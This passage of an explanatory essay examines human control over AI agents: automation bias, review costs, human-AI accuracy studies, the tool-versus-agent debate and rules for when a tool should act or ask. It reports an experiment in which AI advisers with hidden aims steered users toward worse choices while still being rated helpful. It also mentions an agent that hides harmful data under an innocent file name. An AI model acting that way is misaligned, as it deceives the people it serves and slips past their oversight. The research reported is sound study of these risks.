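The Greenfields trial did not test automation bias, because that requires a suggestion that other evidence shows to be wrong. The Transmitter describes a clearer case, a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software. Six people are too few to show how common this is, but the result is a reason not to assume that the best experts are immune.

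Advisers can also give bad advice on purpose. In an experiment published in September 2026, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the design. Each decision had one best option under the stated constraints and three worse ones, such as an overpriced subscription that was hard to leave or, for an emotional problem, blaming oneself. One adviser was neutral, another had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and a third had the same aim and established techniques of influence.

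Participants rated the options before and after the conversation. The two advisers with hidden aims raised the odds that people would prefer the worse option roughly five to eight times. The shift reached 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful. The neutral adviser's rating was higher, at 97.5% for the financial decisions, so people may have sensed that something was wrong with the other two, but most did not sense enough to call them unhelpful.

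These people lost control much more clearly than the Greenfields analysts did, because the adviser was working against their aims. But someone receiving the advice might not be able to tell the two situations apart, since in both the adviser sounds reasonable and the user is satisfied. Following the option an honest agent favors without asking for the other side may do no harm, but the same habit would leave a person exposed if the agent were dishonest or had learned the wrong thing.

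### Measuring the person's share

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, propose a way to calculate how much a person contributes to a decision. Their idea is that if an observer can predict the person's choice perfectly from the machine's output, the person has added nothing. If the machine's output is no help in predicting the choice, the person has decided alone. They write the person's share as

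Resp(*X*) = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*)

where *X* is the person's choice and *Y* is the machine's output. *H*(*X*) is the entropy of the choice, a measure of how uncertain it is before anyone knows what the machine recommended. *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known. The share ranges from 0, when the machine's output fixes the choice, to 1, when the two are unrelated.

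Entropy is measured in bits, and a choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin. Suppose the tool recommends each option half the time and the person follows it with probability *p*, whichever option it recommends. The remaining uncertainty is

*H*(*X* | *Y*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

When *p* is 0.86, as in the Greenfields trial, this comes to about 0.58 bits. The total is 1 bit, so the person's share is 0.58. When *p* is 0.97, the share falls to 0.19.

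A share of 0.58 seems high for analysts who followed the agent so often, and the trial's own estimate suggests a smaller one. If no analyst chose an option merely to contradict the agent, about 72% of the choices would have gone the other way had the coin landed differently, which leaves 28% to the analysts. The 72% measures how many choices depended on the agent's lean. The 0.58 is based on entropy, which measures how hard the choices are to predict, and a person who departs from the tool one time in seven is still fairly unpredictable.

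Pooling people also raises the score. If half the analysts had followed the agent every time and the other half 72% of the time, the overall rate would still be 86%. But the first group would have a share of 0 and the second about 0.86, for an average of 0.43.

Douer and Meyer tested the measure in two laboratory experiments, in which people sorted items into two categories with help from systems of varying quality. They compared the share of responsibility their model predicted for an ideal user with the share people actually had and the share they thought they had. The predictions correlated strongly with both. The main exception was people who were poor at the task but had a very good system. They relied on it too little and so took on more responsibility than was optimal, which means that a larger human share can lead to a worse decision.

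They also concluded that when a system is far more capable than its user, the user's share will be small even if the organisation formally gives them a major role. Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority implies much the same.

The measure is seriously flawed as a test of control because it counts any departure from the tool, even a random one, as a contribution. The table gives the scores of four imaginary reviewers, again assuming that both options are equally likely.

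| What the reviewer does | Agreement with the tool | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overrules the tool when there is good evidence against it | 86% | 0.58 |
| Overrules the tool at random | 86% | 0.58 |
| Ignores the tool and tosses a coin | 50% | 1 |
| Checks every case carefully and always agrees | 100% | 0 |

The coin-tosser gets the highest score and the careful checker gets the lowest, zero. That zero makes sense if the aim is to measure what the person adds to the machine's output, since the result would have been the same without the check. But the score does not account for the fact that the checker would have caught a mistake if there had been one.

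The measure has another problem with permission prompts. The example with *p* at 0.97 matches the approval rate in Claude Code, but it assumes that the tool recommends "allow" half the time and "deny" the other half. Claude Code proposes every action it asks about, so its recommendation is always "allow". Knowing the recommendation therefore removes no uncertainty about the person's answer, and someone who approves 97% of the prompts without reading them gets a share of 1. To apply the measure sensibly, a researcher would have to compare the actions the agent proposed with the ones the person would have chosen.

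A better test of control would check whether people overrule the tool in the right cases. Anthropic's trial with dangerous commands did this for approvals, since everyone could agree which commands the testers should refuse. The Greenfields choices had no right answer, so the coin flips could show how far the agent influenced the analysts, but not whether any particular analyst should have resisted.

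### Feeling in control

In Douer and Meyer's experiments, people had a fairly good sense of their own contribution. This may have been easier than in the Greenfields task, because a simple classification aid gives a verdict that users can keep separate from their own impression. An agent that talks through a problem with someone for an hour supplies arguments, and the person may not remember later which ones they came up with.

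Psychologists study a related feeling, the *sense of agency*, which is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. People may give flattering answers when asked about it directly, so some researchers measure it indirectly through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are.

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) applied this measure to flying. Participants supervised a simulated aircraft whose course sometimes conflicted with another plane's. According to *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, participants then chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. A signal then showed whether they had avoided the conflict, and they estimated how long after the button press it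 came.

The experiment had four levels of automation, and at each level the software took over more of the choosing, entering and carrying out. Participants estimated longer intervals as automation increased, which suggests that they felt less that they were causing the result. Berberian and colleagues also found that the time estimates were related to what participants said about their own agency.

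Researchers disagree about what binding measures. *Forced Yet Free* (2026), a paper on how magicians steer a spectator's choice, cites work with titles such as "Intentional binding is unrelated to action intention" and "Causation, not intentional action, is the root of temporal binding". If the critics are right, the pilots' time estimates reflected how closely the button seemed connected to the outcome, not whether the pilots felt they had intended it. In that case, the participants' direct answers are the better evidence that automation reduced how much control they felt.

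In the flight simulator, felt control at least moved in the same direction as actual control. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, showed that the two can diverge. They built a social media feed with settings that were supposed to change which posts appeared, and studied it through interviews and an online experiment. Some settings worked, while others had random effects. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. The researchers compared the settings to placebos.

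This mistake is easy to make with a feed. Someone who moves a slider towards "popular" sees different posts, but has no simple way to check whether they are more popular than the ones they would have seen otherwise. With a broken thermostat, people notice that the room stays cold. Many settings on an AI agent are more like the slider than the thermostat. A user who tells an agent to "be careful with important files" can't easily tell whether the instruction changed what it did.

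The Greenfields analysts' controls did work, so if they were mistaken, it was in a different way. They made the choices, ran the analysis and submitted the report under their own names. In the flight simulator, people felt less in control as the software took over steps like these. Perhaps people's sense of control depends mainly on who carries out the steps of a decision, and much less on who supplies the reasons. No experiment has tested this directly with AI agents, but it would explain why analysts could feel that a recommendation was theirs even after following the agent on nearly every choice behind it.

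Feeling too little control and feeling too much both have consequences. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* discusses a proposal that operators who lose their sense of agency are slower to take over when automatic equipment fails, because they have stopped relating to the machine as something they control. Feeling too much control can lead people to accept responsibility for results they have no power to change. When the feed in the placebo study surprised people, they often blamed themselves, even if the setting they had used was random.

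## What does human control cost, and what does it gain?

Human control takes time, whether or not it changes the result. Suppose a task takes a person 100 minutes and an AI agent 5 minutes. If the person then spends 20 minutes reviewing the agent's work, the task takes 25 minutes in total, and the speedup falls from twentyfold to fourfold.

| | Agent | Review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
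| Person works alone | – | – | 100 minutes | 1 |
| Agent, no review | 5 minutes | 0 | 5 minutes | 20 |
| Agent, full review | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | 4 |
| Agent twice as fast | 2.5 minutes | 20 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 4.4 |
| Review twice as fast | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 6.7 |
| Instant agent | 0 | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 5 |

If *T* is the time the task takes by hand, *s* is the agent's speed-up and *r* is the time for review, the overall speed-up is *T* / (*T*/*s* + *r*). This can't exceed *T*/*r*, which is 5 here, however fast the agent becomes. Computer engineers call the same pattern Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a program that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole program can run.

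Comparing speed-ups overstates the loss from human review for someone who does the task once. Review reduces the time they save from 95 minutes to 75, a loss of 21%. A company that does the task all day loses much more, because in 100 minutes it can finish 4 tasks instead of 20. Running several agents at once helps only a little, because the person can review one result while the agents produce others but can still review only five in 100 minutes.

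Whether 20 minutes of review is worthwhile depends on the mistakes it prevents. Suppose one result in 20 contains a serious mistake and review catches 60% of these. Review then prevents a mistake in 3% of tasks, so it is worth the time if an uncaught mistake is worse than losing about 11 hours of work. A wrongly coloured spreadsheet is much less harmful than that, but deleting rows from a live database could be much worse.

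### More code and less review

The calculation assumes that people keep reviewing as carefully when there is more to review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company where they didn't. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, each a proposed set of code changes that colleagues can inspect before it becomes part of the product.

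A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 to 44.3. The researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, and estimated that adopting and using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and could have come from better models or from something unrelated to AI.

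The firm as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Keeping to the old review standard would have created a backlog. Instead, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and handled the extra load by approving roughly twice as many without comment as before.

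There was no obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or perhaps much of the old review had caught little. He and his colleagues warn that their measures miss outages and code that will be hard to maintain, so the firm may also have postponed some problems. Its monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose from $42 to $856 in nine months.

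The picture is less clear in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations on GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of the changes without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with such signs. But weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers in the open-source projects it studied closed most AI-assisted changes without any explicit review.

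### From code to finished software

A pull request is only one step towards a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers at several steps. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes ("commits") and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

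Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new effort. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* and effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

[*θA*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + (1 − *θ*)]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when its input rises by 1%, and *σ* measures how easily more input can replace effort. When *σ* is below 1, input and effort are each of limited use without the other. The researchers' results fit a *σ* of 0.25. For illustration, if *θ* is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

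The effort in this model includes designing the software, coordinating with other people and deciding when to publish, as well as review. Demirer and colleagues found another bottleneck after publication. In four large app marketplaces, total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, although the number of new apps grew in most of the marketplaces. Many of the apps may have been poor, or users may have needed longer to find them. A company that abolished human review would therefore recover only part of the gap between code written and software used. The 25% rise in code contributions that Anthropic reported under automated review is also a measure of an early stage.

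### Does the person add accuracy?

Human review would be easier to justify if a person and an AI system together were more accurate than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this on 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which contained 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

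People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (*g* = −0.54).

One team used the same set-up for several tasks, and its AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in pictures. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better by following it every time. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the AI. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied, so this skill mattered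 a great deal.

Most of those systems predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse experiments with newer systems. By October 2026 the agents had covered 420 papers. The pattern was much the same. Generative AI helped people do better than they did alone (*g* = 0.53), but the combination still did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters test the AI by itself. It is also too imprecise to show that the loss has grown since 2024. The agents may have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

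The agents included only peer-reviewed experiments, which usually appear long after the models they test. If newer models are better than people at more tasks, more decisions will resemble the hotel-review task than the bird task. In a more hopeful result from the update, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests people may contribute more by doing a separate part than by checking the whole.

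### Why reviewers miss the AI's mistakes

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied why human-AI combinations disappoint. In their study, 416 people recruited online answered 3,957 questions like those that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous or a chatbot is being deceptive. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the AI model Sonnet.

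Only the humans were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the answers, mostly based on how confident each side was. Across 260 configurations, even the best rule in each did slightly worse, on average, than using the better source alone.

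Showing people the AI's suggestions made them worse at catching its mistakes. In one version, raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, with a short reason for each. Their accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In another, Gemini split each question into parts and filled in most of the answers, and raters' accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. In both versions, raters became more accurate on questions that the model got right, so overall accuracy would show little change, or even an improvement, despite the additional missed mistakes.

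The raters were not domain experts, and the researchers did not design the comparison between assisted and unassisted raters to establish cause. They also chose questions on which both people and AI made mistakes, so people had more to contribute than they would on tasks that the AI nearly always gets right. An earlier study of this kind, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), used GPT-5-mini, a small model well behind the best ones by late 2026. The model answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and combining its answers with those of human raters raised this to only 69.3%. The humans were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions.

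Experts do not necessarily do better. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a later trial in which 70 clinicians and an AI system each made a diagnosis, and the AI then wrote a synthesis noting where they disagreed. The clinicians were 85% accurate when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the assisted clinicians.

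The later trial is more encouraging for doctors, who benefited a good deal from the AI, but it does not show that they improved the AI's results. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), epocrates' synopsis of a *JAMA* article, raises the "uncomfortable possibility" that supervision by physicians may sometimes make AI less accurate.

People are good at knowing what they want, but none of these experiments test that. They score accuracy against an answer key that is the same for everyone. Such a key can't include the traveller's wish to have dinner with a friend in Lisbon, or a user's unstated rule that a colleague's files are off limits. When the right answer depends on such facts, the person has information that the tool lacks, however capable it is. The evidence against human review is therefore strongest for questions like whether a hotel review is fake, and much weaker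 for questions about what to do on someone's behalf.

### What people give up to decide for themselves

People may want control even if it does not improve the result. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey paid participants to predict students' scores on a standardised test accurately. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. In one experiment, just under half chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. About 70% chose it when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points, and the share was about the same when they could adjust by only 2.

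A two-point change hardly matters when the prediction is typically wrong by 17.5 points. The participants apparently wanted some say in the result but cared little how much. This is encouraging for a company with a good model, because a small concession leads more people to use it. But a company can also win acceptance with a control that does almost nothing, much like the random settings in the social media experiment.

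In *The Control Premium* (2014), David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler estimated how much money people would give up to keep control. Participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately estimated each person's chance of success. Based on those estimates, someone who cared only about money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but participants did so 64.9% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings from these bets to control the outcome themselves.

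Overconfidence can't easily explain this result, because the calculation uses each participant's own estimate of their chances. But participants may also have bet on themselves for fun or out of pride, and neither motive is quite the same as wanting to decide.

Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used a design that rules out more of these explanations. A participant could either choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or hand both choices to someone else. Each participant stated the minimum effort the other person would have to make for them to hand over the decision. At that minimum, keeping control and giving it up should have been equally attractive. Each option amounted to a lottery with known chances and payoffs, so the researchers later asked the same participants to price the two lotteries with no decision attached.

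On average, participants priced the lottery they got by handing over the decision about 17% higher than the one they got by keeping it. If deciding had no value in itself, the prices would have been the same. The difference measures how much better a deal participants demanded before they would give up control.

In the example of the 100-minute task, reviewing the agent's work takes up 21% of the time saved, a slightly larger share than participants in either experiment gave up. The comparison is only suggestive, because the participants gave up money rather than time and handed decisions to a person rather than to software. Still, it implies that a preference for making one's own decisions could justify a fair amount of review on a single task, but would fall far short of justifying it for a company that could do 20 tasks instead of 4 without review.

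### Control without the effort

Controlling an AI tool also takes attention, and user studies suggest that people are less willing to give attention than to make other sacrifices for control. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues, 2024) compared two programs that help rejected loan applicants find out what to change. One let users alter any detail and compare several plans. The other proposed a plan, asked how achievable each change would be, and used the answers to improve the next proposal.

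The 12 participants liked the freedom of the first program until it began to take up their time. One said she could express her preferences in more detail but that "it took too much time and confused me". They also praised being able to try elaborate changes, although none of them did. The participants' comments are more useful than the statistics. With so few people, the ratings of the two programs did not differ significantly, and one of the correlations in the paper is 2.6, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

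Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, interviewed 21 computer science researchers about a tool that writes reports on scientific literature. A report takes minutes to write, so they preferred to spend effort at the start rather than receive a bad one. Before writing, the tool lists things it could do, such as adding a section on a certain topic, and users choose among them or edit them. This gave users more control than most such tools, and several asked for still more, including filters for papers and the option to add their own actions.

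But Balepur and colleagues' users disliked answering follow-up questions, because they had to explain their needs again for each report. One wanted the system "to know about me once then act accordingly". Another wanted to be able to switch off the list of proposed actions. The users seem to have minded repeating the effort more than the effort itself, which would also explain why people tire of permission prompts.

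Giving up control can also take effort. In the study by Khurana and colleagues, participants made 192 trial-and-error attempts with the fully automatic assistant and 89 with the guided one. About three quarters of the 192 involved undoing something the assistant did. None of the 20 participants finished a task with the automatic assistant. Six still preferred it, including a professional who did not care how to make shapes in the design program and an older participant who said, "I just want it to do it for me". With a more reliable assistant, participants would have had much less to undo, and more of them might have preferred it.

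### Tools that advise and agents that act

Individuals can decide how much control is worth to them, but companies also have to consider their competitors. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* that developers of advanced AI could avoid much of its danger by building tools instead of agents. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can but only displays them, so the driver decides whether to follow one.

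In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would best achieve some aim. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool reports it to a person, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, and the person decides what to do. Since the hard part is the calculation, he saw no reason why a very capable AI would have to be an agent. People could review a tool's recommendations before acting on them, and could even use the tool to check whether a proposed agent would be safe.

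Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools of this kind would lose to agents for two reasons. The first is economic. A tool has to wait for a person, who is slow and expensive, so anyone who owns a good tool has a reason to let it act. The second is that agents would be more intelligent, because they can choose what to read, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem, and can learn from the results. He argued that a system that can't make these choices will learn less, and so will be worse than an agent even at giving advice.

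Programming assistants have moved in the direction Branwen predicted. They began by suggesting code, then edited files with permission, and now often act with no person approving each step. The software firm that He and colleagues studied shows how competition can erode control without anyone deciding to give it up. Its target counted merged pull requests but not reviews, so developers met the target while human review declined. A firm competing on price or speed would face a similar temptation to reduce human review.

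The size of agents' advantage is less clear. In Demirer and colleagues' data, autocomplete is the closest to a tool that only advises, because the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. Developers with the full range of agents saved about twice as many sets of changes as those with autocomplete alone, but published only about 18% more releases. As long as people handle the later stages, an agent's speed in the early ones helps much less than it seems. Branwen could answer that this is a reason to automate the later stages too, and the firm's automated reviewers are an example.

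Others have replied that developers have options besides slow tools and unrestricted agents. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued that a collection of AI services, each with a limited task, could do what people want from a general agent. He thought people could set the aims and oversee the results without slowing the work in between. This answers the economic argument if oversight at a few points is enough, but it helps less if steps that are each acceptable can together produce a harmful result, as when an agent sends an auditor raw invoice rows under an innocent file name.

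*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals. One use would be to estimate the risk that an agent's next action would cause harm, and to block the action if the risk is too high. Companies could use a Scientist AI alongside agents, so it would not have to outperform them, but it would have to understand what they were doing. Branwen's argument about learning casts doubt on whether it could. Nobody has yet built a Scientist AI capable enough to settle the question.

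Karnofsky's proposal also depends on the person being able to judge the recommendation. Drivers can usually tell whether a route makes sense, but someone who can't follow the reasoning behind a particle accelerator design gains little from being the one who approves it. For advice like that, a tool takes up the user's time without giving them much more control than an agent would.

### Accuracy, accountability and the wish to decide

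People who disagree about how much control is worth may want it for different reasons. If the aim is accuracy, the person should have the final say on tasks they do better than the AI, or where they know something it doesn't. If the AI is better and has the relevant facts, the experiments suggest that the person should often leave the decision to the AI. If the aim is speed, review has to prevent enough mistakes to justify the time it takes.

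Accountability can justify involving a person even when doing so doesn't improve accuracy. A hospital may want a doctor who can explain a diagnosis to the patient and answer for it, even if the AI alone scored as well in the trial. But the doctor can only do this if they understand the case. Sterz and colleagues argue that responsibility requires knowledge as well as power, so someone who approves a pull request without reading it isn't properly responsible for the change, even though their name is on it. An organisation that wants accountability therefore has to pay for the time reviewers spend reading.

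Review also teaches people about the work. He and colleagues point out that developers use code review to pass on knowledge as well as to find defects. When an agent writes the code and an automated reviewer approves it, the product may work while nobody at the company understands it. The rate of undone changes would not show this. In Khurana and colleagues' study, 16 of the 20 participants said that the guided assistant was better for learning the steps. The professional who wanted a finished design had little use for learning them, but it is worth the extra time for someone who will use the software every week, or who will later have to judge an agent's work, since people can lose skills they no longer practise.

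Deciding can also matter for its own sake, as it did to the father whose daughter kept the salt from him and to the participants who priced the two lotteries differently. Improving the tool can't replace this value, because a better recommendation is still someone else's decision. But people care more about making some decisions than others. A traveller might happily spend an evening choosing flights for a honeymoon but resent a single question about the flight to a sales meeting.

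## When should a tool act, ask or stay out?

A traveller who resents being asked about the flight to a sales meeting would still want to be asked if the assistant were about to book the wrong week. A tool that asks only some of the time needs a way to decide when to ask. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) that software should compare the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing, and pick the option with the highest value. He was responding to the debate over direct manipulation and software agents, and thought designers should combine the two.

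His test system, LookOut, worked inside Microsoft's email and calendar program. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something, using patterns learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. If the probability was low, it did nothing, and if it was in the middle range, it asked whether the user wanted help. If the probability was high, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could edit before saving.

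Horvitz also tried to make wrong guesses less disruptive. If a message gave no clear day, LookOut displayed the whole week instead of picking a day. If the user ignored a question from LookOut's animated character, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. In data from several users, people spent longer reading long messages before they wanted help, so LookOut waited longer to offer help with those messages.

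### Comparing the three options

Let *p* be the probability that the user wants an action, given everything the tool can observe. Suppose an assistant sees that a meeting has moved and could change the traveller's flight. A change the traveller wants is worth 10, an unwanted one costs 90, and asking costs 2 in time and distraction. Leaving the flight alone counts as 0. If the traveller always answers correctly, the expected values are:

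- *Act*: 10*p* − 90(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 90
- *Ask*: 10*p* − 2
- *Do nothing*: 0

The second line has no 90 because the traveller stops every unwanted change. Asking is better than doing nothing when 10*p* − 2 > 0, so when *p* is above 0.20. It is better than acting when 10*p* − 2 > 100*p* − 90, so when *p* is below 88/90, or about 0.98.

| *p* | Act | Ask | Do nothing | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
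| 0.10 | −80 | −1 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 0.50 | −40 | 3 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.99 | 9 | 7.9 | 0 | Act |

If the assistant could not ask, it should act only when *p* is above 0.90. In general, acting is better than doing nothing when *p* is above *L*/(*B* + *L*), where *B* is what the user gains from a wanted action compared with inaction, and *L* is what they lose from an unwanted one.

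These values change from moment to moment. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is more annoying to someone who is concentrating on something else, which raises both *L* and the threshold. Someone in a hurry loses more when the tool fails to help, which raises *B* and lowers the threshold. LookOut came with default values, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly.

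### When the reviewer misses most mistakes

In Anthropic's coding trial, testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Suppose the traveller is no better at stopping unwanted changes, but never refuses a wanted one. If *c* is the share of unwanted changes the traveller stops, asking is worth

10*p* − 90(1 − *c*)(1 − *p*) − 2

With *c* at 0.136, this comes to 87.76*p* − 79.76. Asking is now better than doing nothing only if *p* is above 0.91, and better than acting only if *p* is below 0.84. No probability meets both conditions, so asking is never the best option. The assistant should act when *p* is above 0.90 and otherwise leave the flight alone.

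A question is most useful when *p* is 0.90, because acting and doing nothing are then equally good. Asking there gains 9*c* − 2 compared with either, so the traveller would have to stop more than two ninths of unwanted changes, about 22%, for a question to be worthwhile at any value of *p*. If the traveller also refuses a share *f* of wanted changes, the gain falls to 9(*c* − *f*) − 2.

The table applies this to the rates Hossain and colleagues measured with two of their approval screens, keeping the cost of asking at 2.

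| Reviewer | Unwanted actions stopped | Wanted actions refused | Ask when *p* is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.20 and 0.98 |
| Hossain's volunteers, combined consequence shown | 75.8% | 14.2% | 0.78 and 0.95 |
| Hossain's volunteers, ordinary prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 0.88 and 0.93 |
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 0% (assumed) | Never |

But the better screen took volunteers about twice as long. If the penalty for asking with it is 4 instead of 2, the range shrinks to between 0.85 and 0.92, not much wider than with the ordinary prompt. A more informative screen therefore loses most of its benefit if it takes too long to read.

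The conclusion that the assistant should never ask depends heavily on assuming that doing nothing carries no penalty. Suppose that failing to make a wanted change carries a penalty of 60, because the traveller would miss the meeting. Doing nothing is then worth −60*p*, and even the traveller who stops only 13.6% of mistakes is worth asking when *p* is between 0.54 and 0.84. Halving the penalty for a question to 1 would also make asking worthwhile for a narrow range of *p*.

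The calculation also assumes that the traveller is equally attentive however often the assistant asks. People who were asked only rarely, and only about doubtful actions, would probably refuse more of the bad ones than Anthropic's testers did. The calculation is therefore a reason to avoid questions that nobody reads, but only a weak reason to avoid rare ones.

The harm from a mistake may also be smaller than 90. If the airline would reverse an unwanted change, reducing the total harm to 4, the assistant should act whenever *p* is above 0.50, even with a perfect reviewer available, and ask only when *p* is between 0.20 and 0.50. These thresholds apply only if the traveller notices the change before the deadline for reversing it.

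All of this requires a reasonably accurate *p*. Suppose the assistant puts the probability at 0.99 when it is really 0.85. Under the rule it should act, which loses 5 on average, while asking a perfect reviewer would have gained 6.5. An overconfident tool also asks less often, so its user has fewer chances to discover the problem.

### Passing on the cases people handle better

Horvitz's rule starts from how sure the tool is about what the user wants. Researchers on *learning to defer* add how good the person is at the case in question. In training, the model may answer each case or pass it to a person. If it answers, the training process penalises it for its own mistakes. If it passes, the penalty is for the person's mistakes, plus a charge for their time. The model should therefore learn to defer when

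person's error rate + charge for their time < model's error rate

Learning to defer differs from passing on the cases where the model is least certain. Suppose a program reads scans alongside a radiologist and, to save the radiologist's time, should pass on a scan only when the radiologist's error rate is more than 5 percentage points lower than its own. On a blurred scan, the program is wrong 40% of the time and the radiologist 38%. On scans from patients with an old injury that only the radiologist knows about, the program is wrong 15% of the time and the radiologist 3%. A program that passed on its least certain cases would send the radiologist the blurred scan. A program that had learned to defer would keep that scan, because the radiologist is only 2 points better, and send the scans from patients with the injury, where the difference is 12 points.

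Deferring also differs from asking for approval, because the person can decide the case from the beginning instead of seeing the tool's proposal and saying yes or no. That may be worth the extra effort, since raters in the study by Shi and colleagues caught fewer of the AI's mistakes after seeing its suggestions.

The method needs records of how people did on similar cases and some sign in each new case of who is likely to be right. Such signs can be hard to find, as Shi and colleagues discovered when they tried to choose between people's answers and the AI's based on how confident each was. They are even harder to find for personal rules. A model can learn to refer deletions of shared files to the user, but it may have no sign that a particular user considers one harmless-looking folder off limits.

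### Attention as a budget

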